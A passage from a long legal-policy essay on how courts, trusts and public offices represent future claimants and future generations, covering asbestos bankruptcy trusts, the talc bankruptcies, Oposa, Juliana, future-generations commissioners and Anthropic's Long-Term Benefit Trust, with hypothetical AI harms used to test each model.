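The earliest claimants thus received a share twenty times as large as people who applied in 2001. The percentages alone don't show how payments have changed since 1995, because in 2002 the trust raised its standard value for a mesothelioma claim from $200,000 to $350,000. A mesothelioma patient was due $20,000 under the old terms and is due $17,850 now, which buys less than half of what $20,000 bought in 1995. Some lung cancer patients lost more. The standard value for those with heavy exposure but no other sign of asbestos disease was $60,000 before 2002 and averaged $40,000 afterwards, so a typical payment fell from $6,000 to $2,000.

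The forecasts were wrong mainly about the less serious illnesses. In 1983 Alexander Walker predicted 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that there could be over 600,000 if many people with only slight changes on their X-rays applied. By September 2005 the trust had received about 690,000 claims, most of them not for cancer. Cancer rates depend on how much asbestos people inhaled, and forecasters got better at predicting them. Lederer found that cancer claims after 2001 came within 8% of the forecast made that year. Other claims depended more on what proof the trust required and how much it paid. When the trust began checking X-rays, it rejected or downgraded thousands of claims. Claimants challenged the checks in court, and after a 1999 settlement, non-cancer claims rose sharply again.

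A worker who developed mesothelioma in 2004 received something, but less than he would have otherwise, partly because the trust had already paid many people who were much less ill. The trust started with about $2.2 billion, and by 2005 it had paid out $3.4 billion and still held $1.7 billion. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents claimants, says the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million people as of 2026. If the trust had kept paying claims in full, it would have run out of money long before most of them applied.

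The future victims' representative could have pressed for a larger reserve in 1986, but anyone who believed that year's forecast would have thought the fund was large enough.

### Amchem and Ortiz

Other asbestos companies tried to settle future claims without going bankrupt. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a settlement can bind them all once a judge approves it. *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a settlement between twenty companies and everyone exposed to their asbestos who had not yet sued, perhaps millions of people. Some of the named plaintiffs were ill and others were not, but each represented the whole class. The settlement fixed a range of payments for each disease, with no adjustment for inflation, and allowed only a small number of people each year to reject their payment and go to court.

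The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the settlement. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that people who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who had only been exposed needed "an ample, inflation-protected fund for the future". Nobody had negotiated solely for the exposed group, though even *Mullane*, a small dispute over bank accounts, had involved separate guardians for income and capital. She also doubted that any notice could reach people who did not know they had been exposed, or did not realise what the exposure might do to them.

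*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement that class members could not opt out of. The lawyers justified this by arguing that the money was limited, so everyone had to share it. The fund came to $1.535 billion, nearly all of it from insurers, with only $500,000 from Fibreboard. Justice Souter held that the parties had not shown that the money was limited, since they had largely set the limit themselves and the company was keeping almost all of its wealth. He also held that people with present claims and people with future claims needed separate lawyers. Some of the class's lawyers had also settled 45,000 existing cases, and full payment in those cases depended partly on the class settlement. These lawyers therefore had a strong reason to want the class settlement to succeed, even on poor terms for people who were not yet ill.

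The two rulings left bankruptcy as the main way for an asbestos company to settle with future victims.

### How section 524(g) works

Congress had already written rules for such bankruptcies. In 1994 it added section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code, modelled on Manville's plan and a similar one. *Chapter 15 Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts* lists the main conditions, and Krause describes how they fit together:

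1. The company proposes a plan that sets up a trust. The trust becomes the only source of payment for people with asbestos claims against the company, now or later.
2. The court appoints a legal representative for the people who will claim later, usually called the future claimants' representative. This person takes part in the negotiations and can object to unfair terms.
3. The present claimants vote, and at least 75% must accept the plan.
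4. The judge decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the trust can pay present and future claims in substantially the same manner, and whether the plan is fair and equitable to future claimants.
5. If so, the judge issues a channelling injunction, an order that stops people from suing the company over its asbestos and sends them to the trust instead.

By 2011 companies had set up 60 asbestos trusts with about $37 billion between them, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

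Present and future claimants disagree about how strictly to check claims, as well as how much to pay. Someone who can claim now will probably be paid before the money runs out, so fraud by other claimants costs her little, and strict checks would only delay her payment. Someone who will fall ill in 2045 needs strict checks and small early payments so that money is left for her. The dispute over Manville's X-ray audits suggests that this conflict occurs in practice.

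The representative has less power than the living claimants, who can defeat a plan by voting against it. The representative can only object and try to persuade the judge. Unlike a guardian ad litem, the representative has no authority to bind anyone, as Krause points out. This lack of authority protects future claimants from a bad bargain only if the judge examines the bargain carefully, because the injunction will stop them from suing whether or not their representative agreed to it. Appeal courts sometimes reject plans. In a 2013 case about an insulation company, O'Scannlain reversed the approval of a plan that did not comply with the section.

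### Who chooses the representative, and who pays

The judge appoints the representative, but the bankrupt company pays the fees and has usually proposed the candidate. Over 14,000 people had sued the talc miner Imerys by the time it filed for bankruptcy in February 2019. Months earlier, Imerys had hired James Patton, a partner at the law firm Young Conaway, to negotiate for future claimants. Under his contract, his "sole responsibility and loyalty" was to them. Once in bankruptcy, Imerys asked the court to appoint him.

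The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, wanted the judge to ignore the company's preference and consider other candidates. It has made similar objections in other cases, including a 2023 talc case in which it argued that every party should be able to nominate a candidate (Mealey's, *Talc Debtor Says Bankruptcy Court Should Set Process To Select Claimants' Rep* (2023)).

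In the earlier case of *Vara v. Duro Dyne Nat'l Corp*, the company and a committee representing its current asbestos claimants searched together for someone to represent future claimants. The company chose Lawrence Fitzpatrick, who was already doing the same job in nine other bankruptcies. The two sides that would gain most from a generous deal for current claimants had therefore both helped find the person who was supposed to resist it. Fitzpatrick may have resisted it well, but someone who hopes for more appointments has a reason to become known for reaching agreements.

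In *Imerys*, several insurers eventually objected that Patton's firm had represented two of them in another asbestos dispute. Some lower courts had required only that a representative be "disinterested", meaning free of certain ties to the company and its creditors. Krause thought this was the wrong test, because the Code applies it to professionals who must be impartial, such as a bankruptcy trustee's accountants, whereas this representative must take the future claimants' side. She held that the representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, give the future claimants undivided loyalty, and be able to argue effectively for them.

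Patton met the standard because the two insurers had agreed in advance that his firm could take on this kind of work, and the firm had kept him away from the insurers' case. Krause declined to disqualify people automatically for technical conflicts, because few people have the relevant experience and their law firms tend to work on related cases. She also let each bankruptcy judge decide how to choose a representative, so a company may still propose a single candidate.

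Her standard is an improvement, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem. Four of the six insurers had no standing to appeal because the alleged conflict did not affect them, and Krause suspected that the insurers mainly wanted delay. The bankruptcy judge noticed the conflict herself and asked Patton for more information. A busier judge might have missed it, and no future claimant was there to point it out.

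A court can also require separate representatives for future claimants whose interests differ. The American Bankruptcy Institute's case summaries, *§ 524(g)*, include a ruling that Imerys's Italian company needed a separate representative for its potential claimants because they were a different group from those in North America.

Other critics worry about timing. In a prepackaged bankruptcy, the company negotiates the plan and holds the vote before it files, and so before a judge has appointed a representative. According to *Pre-Packaged Asbestos Bankruptcies*, a law review article, the settlements in such plans typically violate insurers' rights in ways that put future claimants' payments at risk. Defenders reply that early negotiation saves legal fees. Green, Patton and Harron, in *Future Claimant Trusts and "Channeling Injunctions" to Resolve Mass Tort Environmental Liability*, argue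 that the trust model has significant advantages for companies and claimants, and describe a bankruptcy that extended it from asbestos to pollution. All three know the system well, but Patton and Harron also earn a living from it. Patton is the Imerys representative, and Harron argued that appeal for him.

### Red River Talc

Johnson & Johnson has tried three times to use bankruptcy to settle claims that its baby powder caused cancer. It denies that the powder contained asbestos. In 2021 it moved the claims into a new subsidiary, LTL, which filed for bankruptcy twice. Courts dismissed both cases because LTL was not in financial distress. In 2024 Johnson & Johnson moved the ovarian and other gynaecological cancer claims into another new subsidiary, Red River Talc, which filed for bankruptcy in Texas that September with a plan worth about $9 billion.

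Randi Ellis had represented future claimants in both earlier cases. The committee of current claimants objected to her reappointment in the second case and appealed (Law360's *Claimants' Committee Appeals FCR Appointment For LTL Management Bankruptcy* (2023)). She kept negotiating after that case ended, and Red River then asked the Texas court to appoint her. ElevenFlo, a bankruptcy blog, reports that Red River proposed paying her $1,250 an hour and disclosed that she had earned $638,810.60 before the filing. Judge Christopher Lopez appointed her in November.

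In February 2025 she objected that the plan gave no reasonable assurance of equal treatment for future claimants, according to Mealey's *FCR, Others Object To Reorganization Plan Of J&J's Latest Debtor* (2025). By the trial later that month, she supported an amended plan, apart from one limited objection. She still reminded Lopez that his decision would bind women who did not yet know they had cancer, and that in earlier cases too much money had gone to people who claimed first.

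Lopez rejected the plan and dismissed the case in March for other reasons (*In re Red River Talc LLC*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2025). He found that at least half of the roughly 90,000 votes could not be counted, mostly because lawyers had voted for clients without proper authority. One lawyer had given more than 11,000 women two working days and a weekend to respond. The plan would also have protected hundreds of retailers and a former Johnson & Johnson company from claims unrelated to Red River's liability, and released other companies without the claimants' consent. The lawsuits it would have ended included a proposed class action seeking medical monitoring for talc users who had not been diagnosed with cancer.

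In April, Ellis asked Lopez to reconsider, arguing that the dismissal would make it harder for some claimants to recover money (Bloomberg Law's *J&J's Future Talc Rep Asks Judge to Revisit Bankruptcy Dismissal* (2025)). Lopez refused within days. Johnson & Johnson had already said it would go back to fighting the claims in court.

Ellis, the future claimants' representative, tried to revive a plan that would have stopped them from suing, and she may have been right to do so. Most women who had taken the company to trial had lost, and the plan's backers estimated that it would pay $75,000 to $150,000 for ovarian cancer. But the company behind Red River was rich, so a woman diagnosed in 2040 may still have a solvent defendant to sue. If a successful claim is worth $2 million and she has a 10% chance of winning, her claim is worth $200,000 before legal costs, and she is better off without the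 plan. If her chance is 2%, her claim is worth $40,000, and she would have been better off with the plan. Ellis had to guess which chance was closer to the truth for thousands of women she could not consult.

### Harm from AI that takes decades to appear

Suppose hospitals use an AI system from 2027 to 2032 to choose drug doses for children, and some of those children develop heart failure as adults because the doses were too high. By 2045 there are 5,000 patients, each with a claim worth $200,000. The developer and its insurers can pay $1 billion in total. Doctors expect another 5,000 cases, but they might be wrong.

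A trust could pay half of each claim straight away, or it could start at 20% and pay more later if the forecast holds. Ignoring investment returns and running costs, each patient would eventually receive:

| | Trust starts at 50% | Trust starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Early patients, if 5,000 more fall ill | $100,000 | $100,000, with $60,000 of it paid late |
| Late patients, if 5,000 more fall ill | $100,000 | $100,000 |
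| Early patients, if 20,000 more fall ill | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Late patients, if 20,000 more fall ill | $25,000 | $40,000 |

A trust can top up early payments that turn out to be too low, but it will struggle to recover overpayments that people have already spent. The Manville trust's history suggests that a representative for patients who fall ill later should therefore argue for low initial payments. However, some of the early patients will then die before the rest of their money arrives.

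The late patients would also need proof. Asbestos victims can often qualify through their work history and the testimony of colleagues, but a patient in 2050 may not know which AI system set her dose when she was six. A representative should therefore ask early for an order requiring the hospitals and the developer to keep their records.

This much carries over because the example resembles the asbestos cases. The patients are alive at the time of the bankruptcy, doctors know the illness and its cause, and money can pay for treatment and support a family. If the developer had gone bankrupt in 2035, before anybody connected the heart failure with the doses, a representative would have had no illness to forecast and probably no claim to negotiate. People born in 2100 would be even harder to help this way, and no fund could compensate anyone for human extinction.

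The developer also could not use section 524(g) as it stands, because it covers only asbestos. A judge might approve a trust without it, as happened in the pollution case, but the developer's parent company and investors could probably still be sued. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release claims against anyone other than the debtor without the claimants' consent. To protect the parent company and investors, Congress would have to write a new section for AI.

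Such a section could apply before anyone was hurt. Asbestos companies accept a future claimants' representative because they cannot get a valid injunction without one. A solvent AI developer that has not yet been sued has no such incentive. Congress could create one by capping the developer's liability for injuries that appear late, on condition that it pays into a fund before releasing a system and that a representative can challenge the amount in court. Because the cap would take away part of future victims' claims, the representative would need the developer's safety tests to judge what those claims might be worth. The developer should pay the representative's fees into court and have no say in who is appointed. It should also have to add to the fund if the forecast turns out too low, a requirement that would have helped the Manville trust in 1990.

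## Oposa, Juliana and public offices for future generations

In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued that the human species holds the earth's natural and cultural resources in trust for every generation. Each generation is a beneficiary that may use what it inherits, and a trustee that must preserve the diversity of those resources and hand the planet on in no worse condition. If a court enforced this trust, everyone who will ever live would have a claim something like the one Helen's grandchildren have against her trustees.

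### A trust without a settlor

In *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, Brown Weiss applies the trust to fresh water and derives three duties from it. The first is to conserve options, for instance by limiting how fast people pump out aquifers that never refill. The second is to conserve quality, which matters most where pollution is nearly irreversible. A large lake such as Lake Superior, for example, may take a century to flush itself clean. The third is to conserve access. Today's users should pay the full cost of their water, so that their successors do not face a much higher price for what remains. A generation can balance damage in one place with improvement in another, so it does not have to leave everything as it found it.

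She treats the matching rights as belonging to each generation as a group. This is her answer to Anthony D'Amato and others, who object that people who do not exist cannot have rights. To enforce these rights, she suggests a representative "similar to a guardian ad litem", who could take part in court cases and administrative hearings. She also wants an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about how others use their powers, to enforce the relevant laws and warn of new dangers. Anstee-Wedderburn's *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* reports that her 1989 book called for such officials at national, regional and international level. Unlike a guardian, an ombudsman would stay in office between cases and could act before anyone had sued.

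The comparison with a trust has gaps. A trustee's duties come mainly from the settlor's terms, and nobody laid down terms for the planet. Gaba (2003), in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust*, accepts that we owe something to future people, but points out that he also has moral obligations to his dog and does not hold his assets in trust for it. He thinks that calling our duty to future people a trust hides the hard questions of where the duty comes from and what it requires.

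Gaba thinks the closest legal match is a charitable trust, which can last indefinitely, needs no identifiable beneficiaries and can be enforced by public officials. Public enforcement is less reassuring for the planetary trust than for an ordinary charity, because governments own or license many of the forests, rivers and minerals in the trust and would often be supervising themselves.

Trustees also have a good deal of freedom, as *Sofer* showed, and Gaba quotes Brown Weiss's warning that it would be wrong to carry "the minutiae of American trust law" into the planetary trust. But without those detailed rules, a judge has only a general instruction to be fair to later generations, and Anstee-Wedderburn found in 2014 that no treaty or rule of customary international law had turned even that into enforceable rights. Anyone who wanted to go to court needed a national law to rely on, and the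 Philippines had one.

### Oposa v. Factoran

In 1990 several dozen Filipino children, acting through their parents, and an environmental group sued Fulgencio Factoran, the minister in charge of the country's forests. They asked the court to order him to cancel every timber licence in the country and issue no more. They said in their complaint that the children represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn".

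According to the complaint, the Philippines had about 16 million hectares of rainforest in the mid-1960s, but by the time of the lawsuit only 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest and about 3 million hectares of poorer secondary forest remained. The logging licences covered 3.89 million hectares, slightly more than all the forest that was left. If loggers and farmers kept clearing 200,000 hectares a year and took the old growth first, it would be gone in a little over four years.

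The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought the children had not identified a specific legal right, that logging policy was a matter for politicians, and that cancelling the licences would unconstitutionally interfere with contracts. The Supreme Court of the Philippines reversed him on every point in *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993). The 1987 constitution requires the state to protect the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology", and Justice Davide held that the children could enforce this right even though it appears among the constitution's statements of policy and not in its bill of rights.

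He then found "no difficulty" in ruling that the children could also sue on behalf of later generations. He reasoned that every generation has a responsibility to the next to preserve nature, so by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also carrying out their duty to protect that right for later generations.

This is the most famous passage in the judgment, but the court could have sent the case back for trial even if the children's lawyers had never mentioned the unborn. The children were living citizens with the same constitutional right as everyone else, and they alleged that deforestation was already hurting people. The minister had not objected to their suing on behalf of a class. A later judge could therefore treat the passage as a remark made in passing, which does not bind other courts.

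Justice Feliciano agreed with the result but wrote separately because he worried about how far the ruling went. He read it as letting anyone sue who might benefit from the action the children wanted, and perhaps letting them sue private companies as well as the government. He also thought the right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" was too general to sue on, since it could cover anything from vehicle exhaust to dynamite fishing. He would have required the plaintiffs to identify a more specific right.

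The Supreme Court addressed in one sentence whether the children were suitable representatives, finding them numerous and representative enough to protect everybody concerned. The class consisted of all Filipinos, including some who worked for logging companies and presumably wanted the licences to continue. That kind of conflict prevented the earlier judgment in *Hansberry* from binding absent class members. The more serious risk for the unborn was that, if the children had lost at trial, the government might have argued that the judgment bound the whole class, so that nobody born later could bring the same claim. The Supreme Court did not discuss this.

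The court did not cancel any licences either. It held that a timber licence is a privilege the state can withdraw, not a contract, which removed the trial judge's main objection to cancelling them. But the companies holding the licences first had to be made defendants so that they could be heard, and it sent the case back to the trial court for that purpose. The families do not appear to have pursued it. The Filipino law professor Dante Gatmaytan later called the case a Pyrrhic victory for this reason. The number of licences fell steeply over the next two decades because of government policy and licences running out, not because of an order in this case.

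### Juliana v. United States

Twenty-one young Americans brought a more ambitious case in Oregon in 2015. They argued that the federal government had violated a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life by promoting fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger. Their co-plaintiffs were an environmental organisation and "future generations", acting through James Hansen as guardian. Hansen is the climate scientist who warned Congress about global warming in 1988. His granddaughter was one of the twenty-one, and the plaintiffs' side chose him as guardian, whereas a judge chose the guardian in *Mullane*.

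Judge Ann Aiken refused to dismiss the case in 2016 and scheduled a trial for October 2018. The government repeatedly asked higher courts to stop the trial, and it never took place.

In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the plaintiffs by two votes to one. To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and that the court can probably remedy the injury. Judge Andrew Hurwitz accepted that at least some of the young plaintiffs had met the first two requirements. One had left her home on the Navajo reservation because of water shortages, and another had been forced to evacuate his coastal home several times because of flooding.

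The plaintiffs failed on the third requirement. They wanted the court to order the government to prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Hurwitz noted that, according to the plaintiffs' own experts, ending the government's support for fossil fuels would not be enough to stop climate change. He also thought a judge supervising such a plan would have to decide, perhaps for decades, whether the government was doing enough, and that those decisions belonged to Congress and the president.

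Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She thought a court could give a plaintiff real help without solving the whole problem, and that delaying irreversible damage would be worthwhile even if the damage could not be prevented. Courts had supervised the desegregation of American schools for many years without a precise timetable, and she saw no reason why the climate case had to be different.

Neither side's reasoning depended on the future generations Hansen represented. The court looked for injuries among the living plaintiffs, so it did not need to decide whether people who did not yet exist could have an injury. Naming a guardian for future generations on the first page therefore made no legal difference to one of the best-known climate cases in the world.

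The plaintiffs then dropped the request for a plan and asked only for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. Aiken allowed this in 2023. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case, and in March 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear it.

### What other courts have been willing to order

*Oposa* and *Juliana* differ partly in what the plaintiffs asked for. A minister can quickly cancel a list of licences, whereas the plan in *Juliana* would have affected transport, electricity, farming and taxation. But judges outside the United States have sometimes gone further than Hurwitz thought he could. Brown Weiss (2024), in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, counts more than twenty countries whose courts have considered future generations or fairness between generations in their decisions. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut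 greenhouse gas emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020.

The order closest to trust law came from India in 2014. Mining companies in Goa wanted to keep extracting iron ore, which is lost to later generations once it is sold. The Supreme Court allowed mining only if a permanent fund was set up for future generations, and it had experts work out an annual cap on extraction. An English court had dealt with a wasting asset in much the same way in 1802.

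Living people brought most of these claims, usually because they or their members expected to be harmed. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, when the burden would fall on the young people who had sued. Their interests overlapped with those of people born later, as the 20-year-old's did in the earlier example of an AI release. Bertram (2022) compares ten such lawsuits in *'For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow'* and sees a growing willingness to engage with disputes between generations. These lawsuits give the unborn some help, but only while someone alive shares their problem.

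In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The General Assembly had asked it to consider those obligations for both present and future generations. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing duties and said governments should take future generations into account when carrying them out. It did not give future generations a claim of their own or name anybody who could bring one.

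### A guardian whom a court appoints

In *Models for Protecting the Environment for Future Generations* (2008), the Science and Environmental Health Network and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic proposed adapting the guardian ad litem to future generations. They suggested that courts could appoint such guardians for lawsuits, and governments could appoint them to review environmental assessments. Companies and communities could also bring one into negotiations over a new project. Some guardians might have standing to sue.

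The proposal offers two rules for deciding what is in future people's best interests. The first is the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a serious threat before scientists have fully proved it. The second is to compare the available alternatives and prefer the least harmful. Both rules are fairly easy to apply to a leaking mine, but they are less useful when every option is risky. For example, delaying an AI system could also delay the cure for a disease, leaving people in 2060 still suffering from it.

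American law already has something close to this guardian for polluted land. Under the Superfund programme, which deals with toxic waste sites, federal, state and tribal officials act as trustees for natural resources. The Environmental Protection Agency must share information and coordinate with them on settlements. The federal trustees can ask the attorney general to seek damages from the polluter. The trustees can act because Congress gave them a definite resource to look after and a legal claim against whoever damaged it.

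The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has defended guardians for future people on more theoretical grounds. In his model, courts would appoint guardians to take legal action when decisions today threaten serious harm to people who come later. Because we don't know those people's tastes, he concentrates on their basic needs. They will need drinkable water and fertile soil whatever they believe or enjoy, so a guardian can argue for protecting these without making more controversial guesses about them.

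A guardian could still pass off his own politics as the wishes of people who cannot contradict him. Concentrating on basic needs makes this harder, because he has to connect his argument to something like water or food. A court that appoints him can also replace him. Another worry is that unelected judges would overrule elected governments. Ekeli replies that future people have no vote, although today's decisions may affect them more than they affect any voter. That seems a good argument for letting somebody speak for them, but a weaker one for letting that person win, since judges are no better than voters at forecasting the needs of 2150.

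The limit to basic needs also excludes some harms that AI could cause. It would cover human extinction, an engineered disease or the collapse of farming. But suppose a government used AI to watch everyone and make itself impossible to remove, while keeping them healthy and well fed. People born under it might think this the worst thing their ancestors could have left them, and a guardian confined to physical needs could not object to it.

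### Israel, Hungary and Wales

Three legislatures have created a permanent office instead. They gave it quite different powers.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, received every bill and could attend any committee debate, though he needed the chairman's permission to attend secret ones. He could demand documents from the bodies he was examining. He could not veto a bill, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion on it, and a delay can be a serious threat to a government with a budget deadline. The Knesset disbanded the commission in 2007. Critics had complained of its cost, and some members felt that it interfered too much in their work, which suggests that it was having an effect.

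Hungary's parliament passed a law creating a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in November 2007, rejected three candidates, and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in May 2008. His office had the strongest powers of the three. Like his Israeli counterpart, he could comment on bills and obtain information, but he could also start court reviews of government agencies' decisions. According to the Network and the Harvard clinic, he could order anyone illegally endangering the environment to stop and to restore the site. He could not stop a harmful project that complied with the law.

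Fülöp's separate office lasted less than four years. In 2012, under a new constitution, Hungary merged its specialist ombudsmen into a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with a deputy responsible for future generations. The deputy can still investigate and advise, but has to persuade the chief commissioner before the office will take a case to the Constitutional Court. The government presented this as a reorganisation of all the ombudsmen, and it may not have been aimed at Fülöp, but future generations still lost their separate commissioner.

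Wales created its office under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The Future Generations Commissioner can advise these bodies, review how they make decisions and publish recommendations, but cannot overturn their decisions. A body that receives a recommendation must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of reaching the same goal. It must also publish its response.

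| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the office-holder | The Knesset's speaker, on a committee's recommendation | Parliament | Welsh ministers |
| Could the office block anything? | No | Yes, if it was illegal and harmed the environment | No |
| Could it cause delay? | Yes, by asking for time to study a bill | Yes, by going to court | Only informally |
| What happened to it | The Knesset abolished it in 2007 | Parliament replaced it with a deputy in 2012 | Still in office |

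The first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, is best known for opposing a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, dropped the road in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. It is therefore hard to tell how much her opposition mattered, but it must have made the decision easier to defend.

The Act offers little to anyone who wants to sue. In a case the same year, a family challenging the closure of a local school argued that the council had failed to comply with the Act. The High Court refused to let this argument proceed because the judge thought the Act set only a general and deliberately vague target, which judicial review was not the right way to enforce. People not yet born are unlikely to have more success relying on the Act than a child who has lost her school.

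Three cases are too few to prove that offices survive by being weak, and France's experience suggests otherwise. Its Council for the Rights of Future Generations, created in 1993, could only give advice. The council's chairman, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 when France resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the council lapsed. In both Israel and Hungary, the office was supposed to warn parliament about its mistakes, but parliament could abolish the office by an ordinary vote or by rewriting the constitution. The people the office represented could not vote against anyone for doing so.

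### The United Nations

Proposals for an international version are older than any of these offices. In 1992 Malta suggested that each generation should have guardians to speak for it in national and international forums. Before the UN's 2012 environmental summit in Rio, campaigners called for a High Commissioner for Future Generations, with support from some governments, but the summit only asked the Secretary-General for a report. Anstee-Wedderburn recommended settling for an office that educates and advises. She thought more ambitious proposals were bound to fail while future generations had no legal rights, because a representative with no rights to enforce "cannot hope to compel or constrain action".

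In September 2024 the UN's members adopted a *Declaration on Future Generations* as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They promised to take the long term into account when making policy, noted the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy for future generations, and agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody standing to sue a government or a company. An envoy appointed under it would have no power to demand a company's documents.

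### A commissioner and a risky AI release

Brown Weiss now wants the planetary trust to cover artificial intelligence explicitly, along with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. She also suggests an ombudsperson who could intervene in court cases and administrative proceedings. This office would combine the two roles she described decades earlier.

Suppose a country has a commissioner for future generations and requires AI developers to get a permit from a public agency before releasing a powerful system. A developer applies to release the life-extending system that carries a 2% risk of killing everyone. The agency is inclined to grant the permit because its own experts put the risk at 0.01%.

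The Israeli powers would probably let the commissioner obtain the agency's copy of the safety tests, but she could not hold up the permit, because her power to delay applied to bills, not permits. The Welsh powers would let her recommend waiting ten years, and the agency would have to explain publicly why it disagreed, which it could do in a page by citing its experts. The Hungarian powers would let her ask a court to review the permit. She might win if the agency had skipped a required test, but if it had followed the rules and believed the more optimistic report, she would probably lose, as a representative at an English blessing hearing would.

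A legislature could make her more effective by borrowing the useful part of each office. It could give her the developer's test results as soon as the application arrives, and ninety days to commission her own report before the agency decides. It could also require the agency to answer that report point by point, and let her go to court if the answer is inadequate. She would still have no veto, but these powers would address the main weakness of the asbestos and trust cases, where the representative often arrived after the other parties had agreed on the facts.

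She would also need protection from what happened to the first two offices. A long single term and a budget fixed in advance would make it harder to punish her for an unpopular report. The legislature could provide that any law abolishing the office takes effect only after the next general election. A later parliament might repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly, while she could still object.

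## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a purpose without beneficiaries

A company's founders can write a duty to the long-term future into its legal documents. A new government cannot simply repeal that duty, whereas a legislature that creates a commissioner's office for future generations can also abolish it. In 2023 Anthropic gave the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect some of the company's directors, and told them to use it with humanity's long-term benefit in mind. The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve a stated aim and has no beneficiaries.

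### How a trust can do without beneficiaries

The beneficiary principle normally rules out purpose trusts that are not charitable, but a statute can make an exception by letting someone other than a beneficiary sue. Under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, a non-charitable purpose trust is valid without an identifiable beneficiary if its purpose is achievable. The deed can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it does not, a court can appoint someone.

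Suppose a widow leaves $1 million to keep her husband's private collection of steam engines running. No beneficiary would lose anything if the trustee let the engines rust. But if the deed named a retired railway engineer as enforcer, he could ask a court to order repairs, even though he has no share in the money.

Cayman Islands law goes further with STAR trusts, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law of 1997. These can serve people, purposes or both, and must have an enforcer. If the post falls vacant and the deed provides no successor, the trustee has to ask a court to fill it. Only an enforcer can sue the trustee, even when the trust has living beneficiaries. Under a STAR trust, Helen, from the £10 million example, would therefore have to rely on an enforcer to sue, as her unborn grandchildren would, unless the deed made her the enforcer.

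That rule is harsh on Helen but could suit future generations. A settlor could name everyone born after 2050 as beneficiaries, and the enforcer would go to court for them, since they cannot go themselves. By default, the enforcer would also have an ordinary beneficiary's right to see the trust's documents. Anthropic chose Delaware, where the drafter of the deed has more freedom to decide who the enforcers are.

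### What the trustees can do

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". They must also consider the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

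Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and they have since filled vacancies themselves after consulting the company. According to Anthropic, they hold no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. By October 2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others were a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

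The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to oppose it, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee. A deed could remove that incentive by barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave.

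The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The 2023 terms also let the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

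*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's 2026 share-offering documents expressly deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees dislike a planned release, they can advise against it, or replace their directors and hope that the new ones stop it in time. It is unclear whether a release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had not seen an explicit requirement that it should.

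### The founders' share

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it became a listed company on November 19. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the votes are divided among them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
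|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, and the founders | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
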